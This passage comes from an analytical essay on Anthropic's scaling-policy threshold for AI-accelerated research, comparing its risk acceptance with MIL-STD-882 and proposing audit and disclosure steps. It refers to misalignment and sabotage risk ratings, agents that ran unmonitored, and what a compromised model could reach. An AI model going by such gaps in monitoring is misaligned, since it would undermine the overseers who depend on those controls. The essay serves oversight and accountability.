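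Doubling the rate is a hard requirement to meet. In the policy's example, training compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, the methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of improvement in one.

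Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that this would require AI to make researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Improving the methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour, so speeding up labour alone improves the methods by less. The estimate comes from a very simple economic model, and the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times.

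Anthropic clarified in April that the threshold meant doubling progress in capabilities, because the February text could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity. The company said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. But if staff estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic would already have passed the threshold under the productivity reading.

### A threshold met on expectation

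In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

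Defence practice has no close equivalent. The target risk in MIL-STD-882 is a forecast, but an official who fields a system accepts its current risk, even if there is a good plan to reduce it. An official can also accept the risk of a future test, because the programme can specify the configuration and the event in advance. Anthropic's expectation was about models it had not finished, so there was no configuration whose risk anyone could accept.

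The November statement therefore makes more sense as an early trigger than as a risk acceptance. An early trigger is useful because stronger security and monitoring take months to build, and a company that waits for proof may have to build them while already running the dangerous model. Each new model will still need its own decision once the company can test it.

Counting expected as well as observed doubling gave little early warning in this case. Anthropic made its announcement five days after METR estimated that progress was already running at about twice the old rate. The words "observe or expect" had been in force since July, so expecting a doubling at that time would have counted too. When Anthropic said in August that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold, it addressed only what it had observed.

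An auditor can repeat a test to check its result, but can check a forecast only if the company has written it down. For each forecast, Anthropic could record the date, the range of speed-ups it expects, its assumptions and the safeguards it will put in place as a result. Six months later, anyone with access to the record could compare the forecast with what happened.

The policy also has a loophole. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. In November, Anthropic declared that the company as a whole had met the threshold, but it still placed Mythos 5.2 below it. On a literal reading, perhaps no model yet counts as highly capable, in which case the review requirement would not apply. Anthropic could close the loophole by treating every leading model as highly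 capable from 10 November.

### What an auditor could check

The table applies the steps of a re-acceptance to the two ratings that caused most dispute.

| Item | Misalignment | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded baseline | Partly met: a public report from February, but under the heading "sabotage" | Partly met: a public report, but Anthropic has since reworded the threshold |
| Trigger | Met: a scheduled report, plus the incidents | Partly met: the schedule worked, but the date on which the expectation arose is unclear |
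| New evidence | Partly met: Anthropic published an analysis, but questions remain | Mostly not visible in public |
| Named decision-maker | Met: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Met for the August report; for the threshold, the policy says only that "we" determine it |
| Stated residual risk | Partly met: "low", with no number | Partly met: "low", with no number |
| Changed safeguards | Partly met: the report describes monitoring and isolation of tests | Partly met: the policy lists the measures, and some are still under way |

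The entries for residual risk are generous, because readers have no way to tell how much more dangerous a "low" risk is than a "very low" one. Anthropic evidently considers the difference important. When it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, the summary of their system card rated alignment risk as "low" and a later section rated it as "very low". On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later, the August report rated misalignment risk as "low".

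The policy requires each report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguard practices that the previous report set out. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing lapses, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for these disclosures because it did not have to make them. However, Casar's office says Anthropic has not fully explained which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anyone deciding whether to accept the remaining risk would need to know this.

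The ratings also received some independent scrutiny. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The terms for the two November documents were much better for readers, because METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

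Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep the public safe or preserve privacy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions targeted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason because METR was assessing the danger of AI progressing too fast, and publishing a method that doubles the pace of research could spread that danger.

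The same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. This complaint is strongest for the August report, in which Anthropic privately admitted that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two. That sentence reveals no training method, so publishing it would not have helped a competitor build anything. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts some redactions as necessary to get METR's assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

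Defence programmes also involve secret information, but under MIL-STD-882 the government gets a copy of the documents behind each risk acceptance, so an auditor with the right clearance can read evidence the public never sees. A similar arrangement for AI would give the unredacted Risk Reports to a government body that has the expertise to challenge them and no stake in Anthropic's competition with other developers.
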